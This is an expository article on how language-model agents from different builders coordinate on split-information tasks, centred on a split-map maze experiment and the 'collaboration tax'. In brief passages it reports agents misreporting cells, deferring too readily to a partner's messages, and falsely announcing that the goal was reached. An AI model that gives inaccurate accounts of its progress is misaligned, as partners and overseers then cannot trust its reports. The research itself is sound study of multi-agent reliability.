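# Collaboration between independently built language-model agents in partially observable tasks

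## Agents from different builders and what each can see

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop to send messages or take actions towards a goal. Companies increasingly deploy these agents alongside agents built by others, and the two may have to complete a task when neither has all the information. Researchers have only recently begun to study how well such agents work together and how much worse they perform than one agent working alone.

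*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of language models on a small grid maze. Each agent receives a copy with about half the cells blank, and the two copies together give the whole maze. The agents have to get from start to goal by writing to each other, one step at a time, and both must agree to a step before it counts. In one transcript, two agents running xAI's Grok-3 go wrong within three messages because they write coordinates in different orders. The first puts the row first without explaining the order, and the second puts the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way, so they don't reveal the mismatch. When the second agent reports a wall at (1,2), it means the cell below the start, but the first takes it to mean the cell to the right. The first agent's own map shows that cell as open, but it accepts the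 report on the grounds that a wall on one map settles the matter. It had also misreported a blank cell as clear. The two then agree to move down, into the cell with the wall.

Each of these agents had a *split view*, meaning it saw one share of a problem whose solution needs both shares. This is a case of *partial observability*, in which an agent sees only part of the state of its task. Two copies of one model working together, as here, are a *same-model pair*, and two different models are a *mixed pair*. Many papers call these "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" instead. Agents are *independently built* if nobody trained them together or agreed in advance how they would communicate, which usually means different organisations made them. The *collaboration gap* is how much a model's score drops when it works with a partner instead of alone.

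Two copies of Grok-3 misunderstand each other even though they are the same model. This matters for interpreting almost every result in the field. If a model does worse with a copy of itself than alone, differences between builders cannot be the reason. Measuring the effect of those differences requires comparing mixed pairs with same-model pairs on the same task.

Split views also arise outside mazes. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of robots with different sensors and of coding agents that read different files because the repository is too large for either one's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Access rights can also split views, since an agent working for a supplier will not see the customer's records. Shi and colleagues point out that limited bandwidth or memory can prevent agents from sending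 each other everything. One robot's sensor readings may also be unintelligible to another. The Grok-3 pair faced no such limit, since the maze was tiny and the agents listed cell after cell. The problem was how the partner read the list.

### What a message format settles

A shared standard is the obvious way to connect agents from different builders. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, mainly to connect models with outside tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), for communication between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as standardising four objects. An Agent Card describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A Message contains text, raw bytes, a link or structured data, and an Artifact is whatever the task produces. A2A's designers assumed that an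 agent cannot see its partner's model, memory, tools or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore has agents discover each other's capabilities and negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data.

A2A could have carried the whole Grok-3 exchange without raising an error, because "(1,2)" is valid both as text and as a pair of integers. A stricter format with separate fields for row and column would have prevented this particular mistake, but someone would have had to foresee that the agents would discuss grids. The format would also need to specify whether rows count from the top or the bottom, and from zero or one. Because the agents could have used any of these conventions, Davidson and colleagues had to convert each agreed route under many such schemes and check every version against the true maze to score the transcripts fairly.

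They raise two general objections to relying on protocols: nobody can define a format in advance for every situation agents will meet, and nobody can enforce one on agents that other parties control. The second objection seems to need some qualification, since companies often adopt standards voluntarily when their customers use them, and a large platform could make A2A a condition of entry. But while such a platform could check the form of a message, it could not check that an opaque agent from another firm takes "the latest version" to mean the file the sender had in mind.

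### How people come to share a description

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people mutually hold their *common ground*, and the work of adding to it *grounding*. On their account, a speaker contributes to a conversation by presenting something that the listener then accepts by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers no. Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until he says "yeah". People aim only for both to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

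Silence is weak evidence of understanding, so people look for positive evidence, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply or a steady gaze. They also try to keep their combined effort low, and how much effort they need depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, but an acknowledgement in typed conversation requires a separate turn. Clark and Brennan expected people to pack more into each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. Agents that exchange text are in roughly the same position as people typing. They can reread everything, but they cannot see a partner look puzzled halfway through a list of cells.

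Some checks that work well for people would not have helped the Grok-3 pair either. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Repetition is enough to check a telephone number because only the digits matter, but repeating "(1,2)" would have confirmed the digits without revealing the misunderstanding. Rephrasing it as "the cell to the right of the start" would have revealed the misunderstanding, because that phrase has only one meaning when both agents orient their maps the same way.

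The maze task derives from an experiment on people. Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, sat pairs of Glasgow undergraduates in separate rooms, each in front of a maze on a screen. Players could see their own position but not their partner's. Gates blocked some paths, and a player could get the gates changed only by guiding the partner onto a switch the partner could not see. Players therefore had to keep telling each other where they were, which they did 1,396 times over 56 games.

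Players used four kinds of description for positions in the maze. The most common, at 37%, was a path to follow, such as starting at the bottom right and going two along and two up. Players also gave coordinates ("C 4"), named a line and counted along it, or picked out a shape in the maze and gave their position within it. Word meanings also varied between pairs, so one pair might use "row" for horizontal lines while another used it for vertical ones. Within a pair, however, the partners converged. Among 20 pairs who played two games, both partners favoured the same kind of description in 10 pairs during the first game and in 19 during the second. About 29% of pairs would have matched by chance.

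The players rarely settled on a way of describing things by discussing it. Pairs explicitly negotiated terms in 15 games, in 9 of them only after they had already finished an entire game, and the agreed scheme then predicted just 59% of the descriptions that followed. According to Garrod and Anderson, players mostly phrased each description by the same rules they had needed to make sense of their partner's last one. If the result jarred, the partner queried it. Players did sometimes check their assumptions directly. In a transcript from the same game, reprinted in *The Challenge of Dialogue*, one of them breaks off to ask, "I take it we've got identical mazes?"

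Copying the partner's phrasing takes little effort and usually works, but a listener who can interpret a description under their own scheme will assume that the speaker uses the same one. This weakness closely fits the Grok-3 transcript. In a five-by-five grid, the centre is "C 3" under at least four coordinate systems, so two people can agree on it while counting from different corners. Start and goal cells on the diagonal can hide a mismatch in the same way. The students also turned to coordinates late. Only 4 of 36 players relied mainly on them in the first game, compared with 11 in the second, and 13 of the 15 games with explicit negotiation involved clarifying a coordinate scheme. The Grok-3 agents used coordinates from their opening messages, without the earlier rounds of pointing at shapes and tracing paths that gave people a chance to discover that they disagreed.

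*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) examines how often people misunderstand each other without noticing. It uses 128 human dialogues in which one person guides another along a route using maps that differ by design. GPT-5 labelled what each speaker meant and what each listener understood, so its errors affect the figures. Listeners misunderstood 1.8% of some 13,000 references to landmarks. The rate was 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps and 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other. The latter made up 7% of the references but nearly half of all the misunderstandings. A partner whose map shows only one such landmark has no reason to ask which one is meant. People seem to be good at this task overall, but to fail when neither partner has any sign that their maps differ.

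### Teammates nobody trained with

Computer scientists came to the problem through work on robots and game-playing programs. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, compared it to strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist, with no common language and no idea who has a phone or knows first aid. They challenged the field to build an agent that can work with "previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which they can all contribute, and named this *ad hoc teamwork*. Other groups of programmers may have built the teammates, which may use different communication protocols or models of the world.

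They propose testing an agent by substituting it for a randomly chosen member of a team that can already do the task, then recording the team's score. The test is repeated over many tasks and teams, for both the candidate and a rival, and the agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The team's score is used to evaluate only the new agent. Its partners are treated as fixed, since their code may be old or belong to someone else, so the newcomer must do all the adapting. Sixteen years later, the problem remains open. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark study covering three standard cooperative games, found no training algorithm that consistently did best with unfamiliar partners.

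Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked a narrower question: what training method should designers all use if they build agents separately and cannot agree on a strategy, but their agents will have to cooperate? The agents meet once, with no time to learn about each other. This problem is called *zero-shot coordination*, and a game with ten levers shows why it is hard. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by *self-play*, with a copy of itself as its partner, will settle on one of the nine and score 1. Another designer's agent will probably have settled on a different one, so the two will score nothing when they are paired in *cross-play*. If both players choose at random among the nine, their expected score is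 1/9, or about 0.11. They should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

A *convention* is one of several equally good ways of acting that is useful only if the partner shares it, such as a habit of pulling the fourth lever. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent can learn its partner's conventions during play, and the partner may be almost anyone competent. In zero-shot coordination, an agent cannot learn them during play, but it may assume that its partner's designer was preparing for the same situation.

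Open conversation loosens the restrictions in both problems. Agents that can talk can agree on a lever by naming it. They can also ask questions and change course during the task, which the lever players cannot. Language models from different companies have also learned from much of the same human writing, so they start with shared words and habits. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded these by leaving the levers unlabeled. In that respect, independently built language models are less independent of each other than the agents of 2010 or 2020 were, and one might have expected the coordination problem to disappear.

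The maze transcript suggests that agents can still fail to coordinate on a convention even when they can talk. Coordinates can be written row-first, as in matrices, or column-first, as in graphs. If the agents don't say which order they are using, they depend on happening to pick the same one, as in the lever game. Unlike players in that game, they could have avoided the problem with one sentence about the order of the numbers.

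One transcript is not enough to tell how much any of this matters. An experiment to measure the loss needs a fair baseline, because an agent that holds both half-maps may already do worse than it would with one complete map, and that part of the drop has nothing to do with partners. To find the causes, the experiment has to separate the effects of misread notation, poor planning, misreporting like the first agent's blank cell, and having a different model as a partner. Testing whether the loss holds across models requires comparing models from different years as well as different companies. Grok-3 dates from 2025, and a gap among models of that year might close as models improve in general, or might persist if their training gives them little reason to check what a partner means.

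## What theory predicts when a team's information is split

Economists and computer scientists studied teams with divided information long before language models. Under their usual assumptions, two agents that each see only part of a maze but can talk freely should do as well as if both saw all of it. Independently built agents do not meet all of those assumptions, so they may do worse.

### Describing the task

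The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) built the Dec-POMDP from an older model of one agent with incomplete information, by giving each of several agents its own observations. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines a Dec-POMDP by nine elements, which fit the split-map maze as follows.

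| Element | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states | The full map, the current position and the messages so far |
| $n$ | Number of agents | Two |
| $\mathcal{A}^i$ | Actions open to agent $i$ | Messages, including proposing or accepting a step |
| $\mathcal{O}^i$ | What agent $i$ observes | Its half-map and its partner's messages |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | How actions change the state | A step that both accept changes the position |
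| $\mathcal{R}$ | Reward, shared by all agents | Credit for a valid route |
| $T$ | Time limit | The maximum number of turns |
| $\gamma$ | Discount on later rewards | 1 if speed does not matter |
| $\rho_0$ | Distribution of starting states | How the experimenters generate mazes |

An agent chooses each action using its own history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and a *joint policy* contains one policy per agent. Because the agents choose separately, the probability of a combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities. One agent's half-map can therefore affect the other's choices only through messages or visible changes in the world.

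Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, call a task *jointly fully observable* if the agents' observations together determine its state, as when two agents each see a different half of a map. They add messages to the model and attach a cost to each. If messages are free and reveal the full state, constant communication is optimal and lets the agents act as well as a team in which everyone sees everything. When every message costs the same, sending raw observations works at least as well as sending anything else, so the agents don't need an elaborate language.

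This is why the predicted loss in the maze is zero. But Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents share a language and can work out their policies together before the task starts. The two Grok-3 agents shared English but not a convention for the order of coordinates, and nobody had planned their conversation.

Planning becomes very hard when agents cannot communicate freely. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles that must fit their neighbours. The environment shows each agent one position, and each agent names a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can be sure of avoiding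 the penalty only if they memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid beforehand. The result describes the worst case for a planner who must settle everything in advance, and two agents discussing a small maze have a far easier problem.

### Self-play and cross-play

The *self-play return* of a joint policy $\pi$ is the total reward it can expect when every agent follows its own part of that policy. Written out, the definition that Chirra and colleagues use is

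$$J_{\text{SP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at time $t$, which depends on the state and on every agent's action. For cross-play, each builder produces a complete joint policy, with a part for every role, and Chirra and colleagues average the return over all the ways of assigning builders to roles. Two builders with joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ can fill two roles in two ways:

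$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\right].$$

The subscript gives the builder and the superscript gives the role.

Suppose a pair scores 1 if both agents write coordinates in the same order and 0 otherwise. Each builder trains both roles together, and training settles on row-first or column-first with equal probability. In self-play the two roles always match, so the return is 1. When two builders' agents meet, their orders match half the time, so the expected cross-play return is 0.5. Any particular pair of builders will get either 1 or 0, so testing one pair reveals little about the average. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same arithmetic for robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right, where robots from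 separate training runs crash half the time.

Hu and colleagues trace such failures to symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a problem that leave it unchanged. A robot heading for the middle of a room faces the same task if someone flips the map and swaps "up" with "down". Their training method, *other-play*, pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, so that it learns strategies that still work after relabelling. Treutlein and colleagues showed that this is not always enough, because several strategies can tie for best under other-play and still be incompatible with each other. A shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem, but it is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. People often solve such problems by drawing on what the options mean to them, for instance when two friends who have lost each other in New York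 each guess where the other will go. The theory omits these shared meanings, though language models may well have them.

Language models also differ from the agents in this example because nobody trained two copies of a model together as a pair. The copies have the same weights, but each may pick a notation afresh in every conversation. Suppose a model writes row-first with probability $p$ and neither copy checks the other's notation. Two copies then match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.82 for $p = 0.9$ and only 0.5 for $p = 0.5$. If the partner is a different model that writes row-first with probability $q$, the pair matches with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. This is lower than the average of the two same-model rates by exactly $(p-q)^2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the same-model rates are 0.82 and 0.52, which average 0.67, and the mixed rate is 0.09 lower, at 0.58. In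 this simple case, mixing models adds a loss only to the extent that their habits differ, and the rest of the loss already occurs in same-model pairs.

### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, propose a measure that applies to any task with a split view and a grader that scores answers from 0 to 1. For a model $M$ and a task $T$,

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo-full}}(M,T) - s_{\text{same-model pair}}(M,T).$$

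In the *solo-full* condition, one agent receives the whole problem, answers it and gets one chance to revise. In the pair condition, two copies of the model each receive half of the problem and exchange messages. The tax is the mean solo score minus the mean pair score, with each mean taken over 50 runs. A model that averages 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair has a tax of 0.3, or a third of its solo score. For a pair of different models, the tax is calculated from the stronger model's solo score.

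Sun and colleagues also run a *solo-distributed* condition, in which one agent receives both split views and combines them alone. The drop from solo-full to solo-distributed measures how hard the views are to combine, and the drop from solo-distributed to the pair measures how much performance is lost by combining them with a partner. The two drops add up to the tax.

Sun and colleagues base the tax on the economic theory of teams, which Marschak introduced in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Arrow (1982) explains in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that Marschak wanted to bring the cost of information into the study of organisations. In this theory, team members share one goal, but each must decide using only the information they have. The team must choose everyone's decision rules in advance.

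In Arrow's example, each manager knows only their own stock of one resource. Joint production uses equal amounts of every resource and wastes any surplus, but managers can instead put some of their stock to a less valuable use. Arrow proves that the best rule is for each manager to contribute everything up to a common ceiling and put the rest to the other use.

In one example, two managers have independent stocks, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One unit of each resource makes a product worth 1, and a unit of either resource put to its other use is worth 0.25. The best ceiling on what each manager commits to the product is then 0.5, which gives the team an expected total value of about 0.35. If the managers could tell each other their stocks for free, they could expect about 0.42. Without that information, they lose the difference even though they follow the best possible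 rules and misunderstand nothing.

Marschak's theory compares the best rules for a team that shares all its information with the best rules for a team that does not. The collaboration tax compares the performance of two arrangements of actual models, both of which may be far from optimal. This difference matters for both propositions that Sun and colleagues prove about the tax.

#### Information dominance

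By this proposition, the tax cannot be negative if the lone player makes the best possible use of the full problem. To prove it, Sun and colleagues treat the pair and its conversation as a procedure that takes two half-views and produces answers with certain probabilities. A lone player with the full problem could reconstruct both halves and produce the same answers with the same probabilities, so the best policy for a lone player must score at least as well as the pair.

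No language model is an optimal lone player. Working alone on a complete problem, a model may make a mistake that a partner would have caught, and a conversation gives two agents more chances to revise than the single review in the solo condition. Negative taxes are therefore possible, and Sun and colleagues found them for two strong models on constraint puzzles. These cases don't contradict the proposition, because it assumes an optimal lone player. When the solo score is high, a negative tax can only be small, because no score exceeds 1. A model that scores 0.95 alone, for example, cannot have a tax below −0.05. This limit is one advantage of testing pairs on tasks that a single model almost always solves.

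#### Max-superadditivity

Cooperative game theory assigns a value $v$ to each group of players, meaning what that group can achieve. A two-player game is *max-superadditive* if the pair achieves at least as much as its better member alone:

$$v(\{1,2\}) \ge \max\left(v(\{1\}), v(\{2\})\right).$$

Sun and colleagues prove that the tax is positive exactly when this condition fails. The proof is a single substitution. They define each player's value alone as its solo-full score, so the tax is the larger of those two values minus the pair's value. The proposition restates this definition in game-theoretic terms and adds no new prediction.

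A positive tax shows only that one agent with all the information would do better than the pair, not that the agents would be better off without each other. That comparison is little help when a supplier's agent is not allowed to see the customer's records. A player's value alone normally means what it could achieve with its own resources, which here would be half the map, but Sun and colleagues give the lone player the full problem. Suppose a model scores 0.9 with the whole problem, 0.6 in a pair and 0.2 with only its half. The pair violates max-superadditivity, yet each agent does three times as well with a partner as it would by guessing from its own half. Sun and colleagues do not measure this benefit, because none of the four conditions they test gives a lone agent just one half.

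Sun and colleagues change the meaning of $v$ again for their mixed pairs, defining a player's value alone as the score of two copies of that model working together. For GPT-5 this score is 0.932, compared with 0.994 when one copy has the full problem. A violation in these results means that a strong model does worse with a weaker partner than with a copy of itself, as one would expect.

Sun and colleagues also divide each pair's score between its two agents using *Shapley values*, which average what an agent adds by joining first and by joining second. In every mixed pair, both agents' shares are lower than their individual values, but even perfect collaboration would have produced this result. Both shares fall below the individual values whenever those values add up to more than the joint score. The joint score can't exceed 1, and the individual values add up to more than 1 in all the mixed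 pairs they tested. For example, two agents that score 0.9 individually and 1 together would get shares of 0.5 each.

### Two sources of loss

Incompatible conventions can cause a loss even when nothing is hidden, as in the lever game. Arrow's managers, by contrast, agree on their rules, but neither knows the other's stock. Goldman and Zilberstein list reasons why agents might not share such information, including limited bandwidth, the effort of working out what to send, and the risk of revealing it to competitors. Messages may also fail to arrive or contain errors.

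When agents in conversation use different notations, a true report from one can leave the other with false information. The second Grok-3 agent reported a wall correctly in its own notation, but its partner read the report in another notation and took it to mean something false. Agreeing on a notation would have prevented that error, but not the first agent's misreport of a blank cell, which was wrong in any notation.

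Sun and colleagues deliberately choose tasks that agents can describe in several equivalent ways. They argue that if both agents automatically used the same format, one could send its view to the other and the pair could match the solo score without having to coordinate. For mazes, their grader tries sixteen combinations of origin, orientation and axis order. Two agents that each picked a combination at random, without discussing it, would have a one-in-sixteen chance of picking the same one. The tax is therefore measured on tasks that leave plenty of room for misunderstanding, and it may overstate the loss in work where a file format or database already fixes the notation.

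The theory does not predict how large the loss will be for a given model. An optimal policy depends on the task, whereas a language model has habits from training that no one optimised for that task. The definition implies only that a model's tax cannot exceed its solo score, and the zero tax predicted for free and perfectly understood messages is a benchmark rather than a forecast. Even in the coordinate example, predicting the loss requires knowing how often each model uses each notation, how often it states which one it is using, and whether its partner asks if the notation is not stated. Researchers can learn those frequencies only by observing the models at work.

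## The split-map maze experiment

Davidson and colleagues tested how 32 language models collaborate by having each one attempt the same small mazes alone and with a copy of itself. The models came from ten developers and were all available by late 2025. One agent can solve a maze alone, which gives a baseline for collaboration, and a program can check any route, however the agents describe it.

### The maze and the instructions

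The main experiments use 6×6 grids in which about 30% of the cells are walls and the shortest route averages 7 to 9 steps. At this size most of the models can solve the maze alone. A program splits each maze into two half-maps. Davidson and colleagues print a smaller example with their prompts, shown here with the two copies merged on the right:

```
First copy     Second copy    Whole maze
@ . ? ? ?      @ ? . . .      @ . . . .
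. ? . . ?      ? . ? ? #      . . . . #
# ? ? ? .      ? # . . ?      # # . . .
? . . . ?      # ? ? ? .      # . . . .
. ? ? # *      ? # # ? *      . # # # *
```

The start is `@`, the goal is `*`, a dot is an open cell, `#` is a wall and `?` is a hidden cell. One shortest route takes eight steps: two right, two down, two right and two down. Of the seven cells between start and goal on that route, the first agent can see three and the second can see the other four. The second agent does not know whether any first step is safe, because both cells next to the start are hidden on its copy. The first agent can see that both are open, but it cannot see a safe second step from either of them.

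Each agent's instructions say that it is playing with another agent whose map hides different cells. Each move is to an adjacent cell, but not diagonally, and takes effect as soon as both agents agree to it. Stepping into a wall ends the game, and the agents must say a set phrase when they reach the goal. The instructions also say that the game is timed and the agents should hurry, but not how to write positions, what to share or who should lead.

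The set-up does not update the pair's position on the map or report collisions. At every turn, an agent sees its original half-map, the rules and the conversation so far, so it has to work out the pair's current position from the conversation. If the agents lose track of their position, they can continue for many turns, choosing moves based on the wrong location.

Passing messages between two models also takes some engineering, because chat interfaces are designed for a user and an assistant. Davidson and colleagues put the partner's messages in the user's place, with a label marking them as coming from another agent. They didn't present the conversation as a script because models are mostly trained to reply to messages, not to continue scripts. They included the label because models trained to help users can be too agreeable towards them. The label probably reduces this problem without removing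 it, since the partner's messages still appear where a user's would. An agent that defers to messages in that position may accept a false report from its partner, a risk that a model working alone doesn't face.

### Three conditions and two scores

Each model did 100 maze runs in each of three conditions: solo-full, solo-distributed (one agent with both half-maps) and a same-model pair that could talk for up to 50 turns. A lone agent submitted its whole route as a list of coordinates and then had one chance to review it, which Davidson and colleagues call a "critic" step. They fixed the random seeds so every model faced the same mazes.

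The pairs could write however they liked, so no simple program could extract their routes. Instead, GPT-4.1 read each transcript and listed the moves that both agents had accepted. It also recorded whether they seemed to count from zero or one, which corner they started from, whether they put the row or column first, and whether they used numbers, letters or directions. A program then converted the moves under the many possible schemes and kept the most favourable result.

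The *success rate* is the share of runs in which the route is correct all the way from start to goal. The *weighted outcome* also gives credit for partial progress:

$$\text{weighted outcome} = \frac{a-b}{a},$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from the start and $b$ is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has 8 steps and a pair stops 2 steps from the goal, it scores $(8-2)/8 = 0.75$. A pair that never leaves the start scores 0. A pair that wanders down a side passage and stops 10 steps from the goal scores $(8-10)/8 = -0.25$, so a bad route can score worse than no route.

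The two scores can give very different impressions. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini had a success rate of 0.01 but an average weighted outcome of 0.39, which on an eight-step route is like stopping about five steps short. Readers could mistake the weighted outcome for the share of mazes solved, but it includes the progress the pair made before failing, which the success rate leaves out.

If each step of an eight-step route has the same chance of being right, and the first wrong step ends the run, a weighted outcome of 0.39 implies a chance of about 78% per step, and about 14% of runs would reach the goal. Two copies of Grok-3 come close to this pattern, with a weighted outcome of 0.41 and a success rate of 0.13. The GPT-4.1-mini pairs are unusual because they made similar progress on average but almost never finished. One possible reason is that they tended to give moves as directions without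 sharing their maps, which makes it harder to keep track of a position over many moves.

### The main result

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when they could see all of it, and most had a weighted outcome above 0.5. For about a third of the models, the score already fell reliably when one agent had to combine two half-maps. Nearly all of them then did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. GPT-5 was close to an exception, with a weighted outcome of 0.99 and a success rate of 0.97 in pairs.

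For the models that struggled with two half-maps, solo-distributed is the better baseline. Sun and colleagues, who included the maze among their 32 tasks, found that merging the views usually reduced scores only slightly. In results pooled across eleven models, one agent holding both views kept 93–99% of its full-information score, and 80–86% of the total loss appeared only when a second agent joined. Many of those tasks have no map, so the figures do not show that merging is equally easy in a maze.

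GPT-4.1-mini solved the mazes alone, so a low paired score does not mean that a model cannot solve them. But poor collaboration may not explain the whole drop from solo to paired scores, because the scoring and other differences between the two tasks could also contribute.

### What the Grok-3 agents overlooked

The Grok-3 exchange shows that a pair can miss clear evidence of a misunderstanding. The two agents wrote coordinates in different orders, but the first also gave a direction when it proposed moving "right" to (1,2). The second replied that its map had a wall there, although the cell to the right of the start is hidden on its map. It would have found the problem if it had checked the word "right" against its map.

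Another warning was that the agents' lists of cells conflicted. The second agent named four walls, at (1,2), (3,5), (4,1) and (6,2), but the first had just listed three of those cells as clear. Either at least one report was wrong or the agents were using different notations. In the part of the exchange that Davidson and colleagues print, the first agent addresses only the conflict at (1,2).

The lists still conflict if the second agent's coordinates are reversed. Its walls would then be at (2,1), (5,3), (1,4) and (2,6), and the first agent had called three of these clear as well. So in either order, at least three cells were wrong in one list or the other. Besides agreeing on a notation, the agents would have had to compare their lists and reread their own maps wherever the lists differed.

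### Can the scores be trusted?

Davidson and colleagues checked the grader on transcripts from 15 models, with similar numbers of successes and failures where possible. They measured agreement on success with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. When GPT-4.1 graded the same paired transcripts three times, kappa was 0.87. When they compared GPT-4.1 with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.77. Both figures were higher for solo answers, at 0.99 and 0.91, as one would expect, since a list of coordinates is easier to read than a negotiation.

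Graders disagreed mostly about runs that GPT-4.1 had counted as successes. At least one other grader disagreed with GPT-4.1 on 29% of those runs, compared with 5% of the failures. This matters for any single run, but taking the majority verdict changed the average weighted outcome by only about 0.01. Random grading errors are therefore much too small to explain a large gap. But agreement between graders cannot reveal errors in the program that converts their output, because the same program is used for every grader.

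One such error affected GPT-5. In one printed exchange, it called the top-left cell "r1c1" and the next cell to the right "r1c2". This notation labels the row and the column, which rules out the confusion that caused the Grok-3 pair to fail. The conversion program did not recognise the notation and marked correct routes as failures. Davidson and colleagues attribute GPT-5's failures on the 6×6 mazes to this problem, so its true paired score is probably even closer to perfect.

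Some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 failed instead because the two agents explored the maze separately. In one exchange, the first agent said it was moving down, and the second replied by moving right. The scoring program requires a single position, so it counted this as a failure. The agents arguably broke the rule that both must agree to a move. However, they were never told that they shared a position, and the instructions' wording about coordinating "your movements" could easily suggest two players. Davidson and colleagues say that such unanticipated strategies were rare and do not account for the overall gap. But they give no count for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is hard to know how much the wording of the task affected its paired weighted outcome of 0.48.

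Cohere's Command A sometimes said the closing phrase too early because it hallucinated that the pair had reached the goal. By the time Davidson and colleagues noticed, the experiment was too large to repeat with new instructions, and they treat the scores of Command A and the related Command R as lower bounds. The problem can also occur in newer, stronger models. In one of Sun and colleagues' maze transcripts, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended the run after four messages and one agreed move, for a score of 0.083. It seems wrong to discard these runs as technical faults, since a deployed agent that announces success too early would also be a poor partner. However, a lone agent cannot fail in this way because it never has to say the phrase.

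All three problems lower paired scores but not solo scores, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The search for the most favourable notation can instead raise paired scores. The Grok-3 agents agreed to move "down to (2,1)". That cell is a wall if the coordinates are read row-first, but it is the open cell to the right of the start if they are read column-first. If the grader recorded the coordinates but not the word "down", the program could credit the pair with a legal step that the two agents had understood differently.

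The maze's format also matters. *SpatialBench* (2026), a set of maze tests for language models, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 5×5 mazes in two formats. The model scored 86% when the maze came as a sequence of tokens and 34% when it came as a visual grid. In the split-map experiment, two copies of that model succeeded on 64% of larger mazes, also drawn as grids. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model's maze score seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Davidson and colleagues use the same kind of grid in all three conditions, so the format alone does not create the gap between conditions. It could still widen the gap, because paired agents have to describe the grid to a partner who cannot see it, and if they misread a cell, they give that partner false information.

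### Context length and turn limits

Running out of context is unlikely to explain why a model might do worse in a pair than alone. Davidson and colleagues found that the runs typically ended within 20 to 40 messages, with median message lengths below 100 tokens. That comes to a few thousand tokens, far fewer than these models can take in. This does not show that the models kept track of everything in the conversation, because an agent still has to reconstruct its position from a series of proposals, corrections and agreements.

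The 50-turn limit also seems generous. An eight-step route allows about six messages per step, and agents can accept one move and propose the next in the same message. Failed runs rarely reached the limit. Some runs were very slow, however. In one, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open cell on the way to the goal and used all 50 turns.

Sun and colleagues found that the limit mattered more in their version of the maze. Their pairs had up to 50 exchanges, and 20.8% of maze runs reached that cap, the highest share for any task, compared with about 4% across all 32 tasks. Removing the capped runs reduced the average loss across all tasks from 28.1% of the solo score to 27.4%. They conclude that reaching the cap is a symptom of failed coordination, not a cause of the loss. This is plausible, since capped runs on spatial tasks averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.46 for runs that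 ended by themselves. But an average over 32 tasks is weak evidence about the one where the cap mattered most, and deleting unfinished runs does not show how they would have ended. Letting the capped maze runs continue would be a better test.

### Hurrying and reviewing

Solo and paired agents are both told that the game is timed and that they should hurry. Solo agents are also told that they have one attempt and should plan their moves carefully, and they are asked for their reasoning along with the complete route. The paired instructions include neither request, so only the solo agents get some encouragement to slow down.

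This could matter a lot for collaboration, because asking which number is the row takes a message, and an agent that believes it is being timed may skip the question. Davidson and colleagues varied the size of the maze and the density of its walls, but they don't report a comparison without the instruction to hurry. An easy check would be to run the same pairs without that line, or after adding the request to plan carefully that solo agents received.

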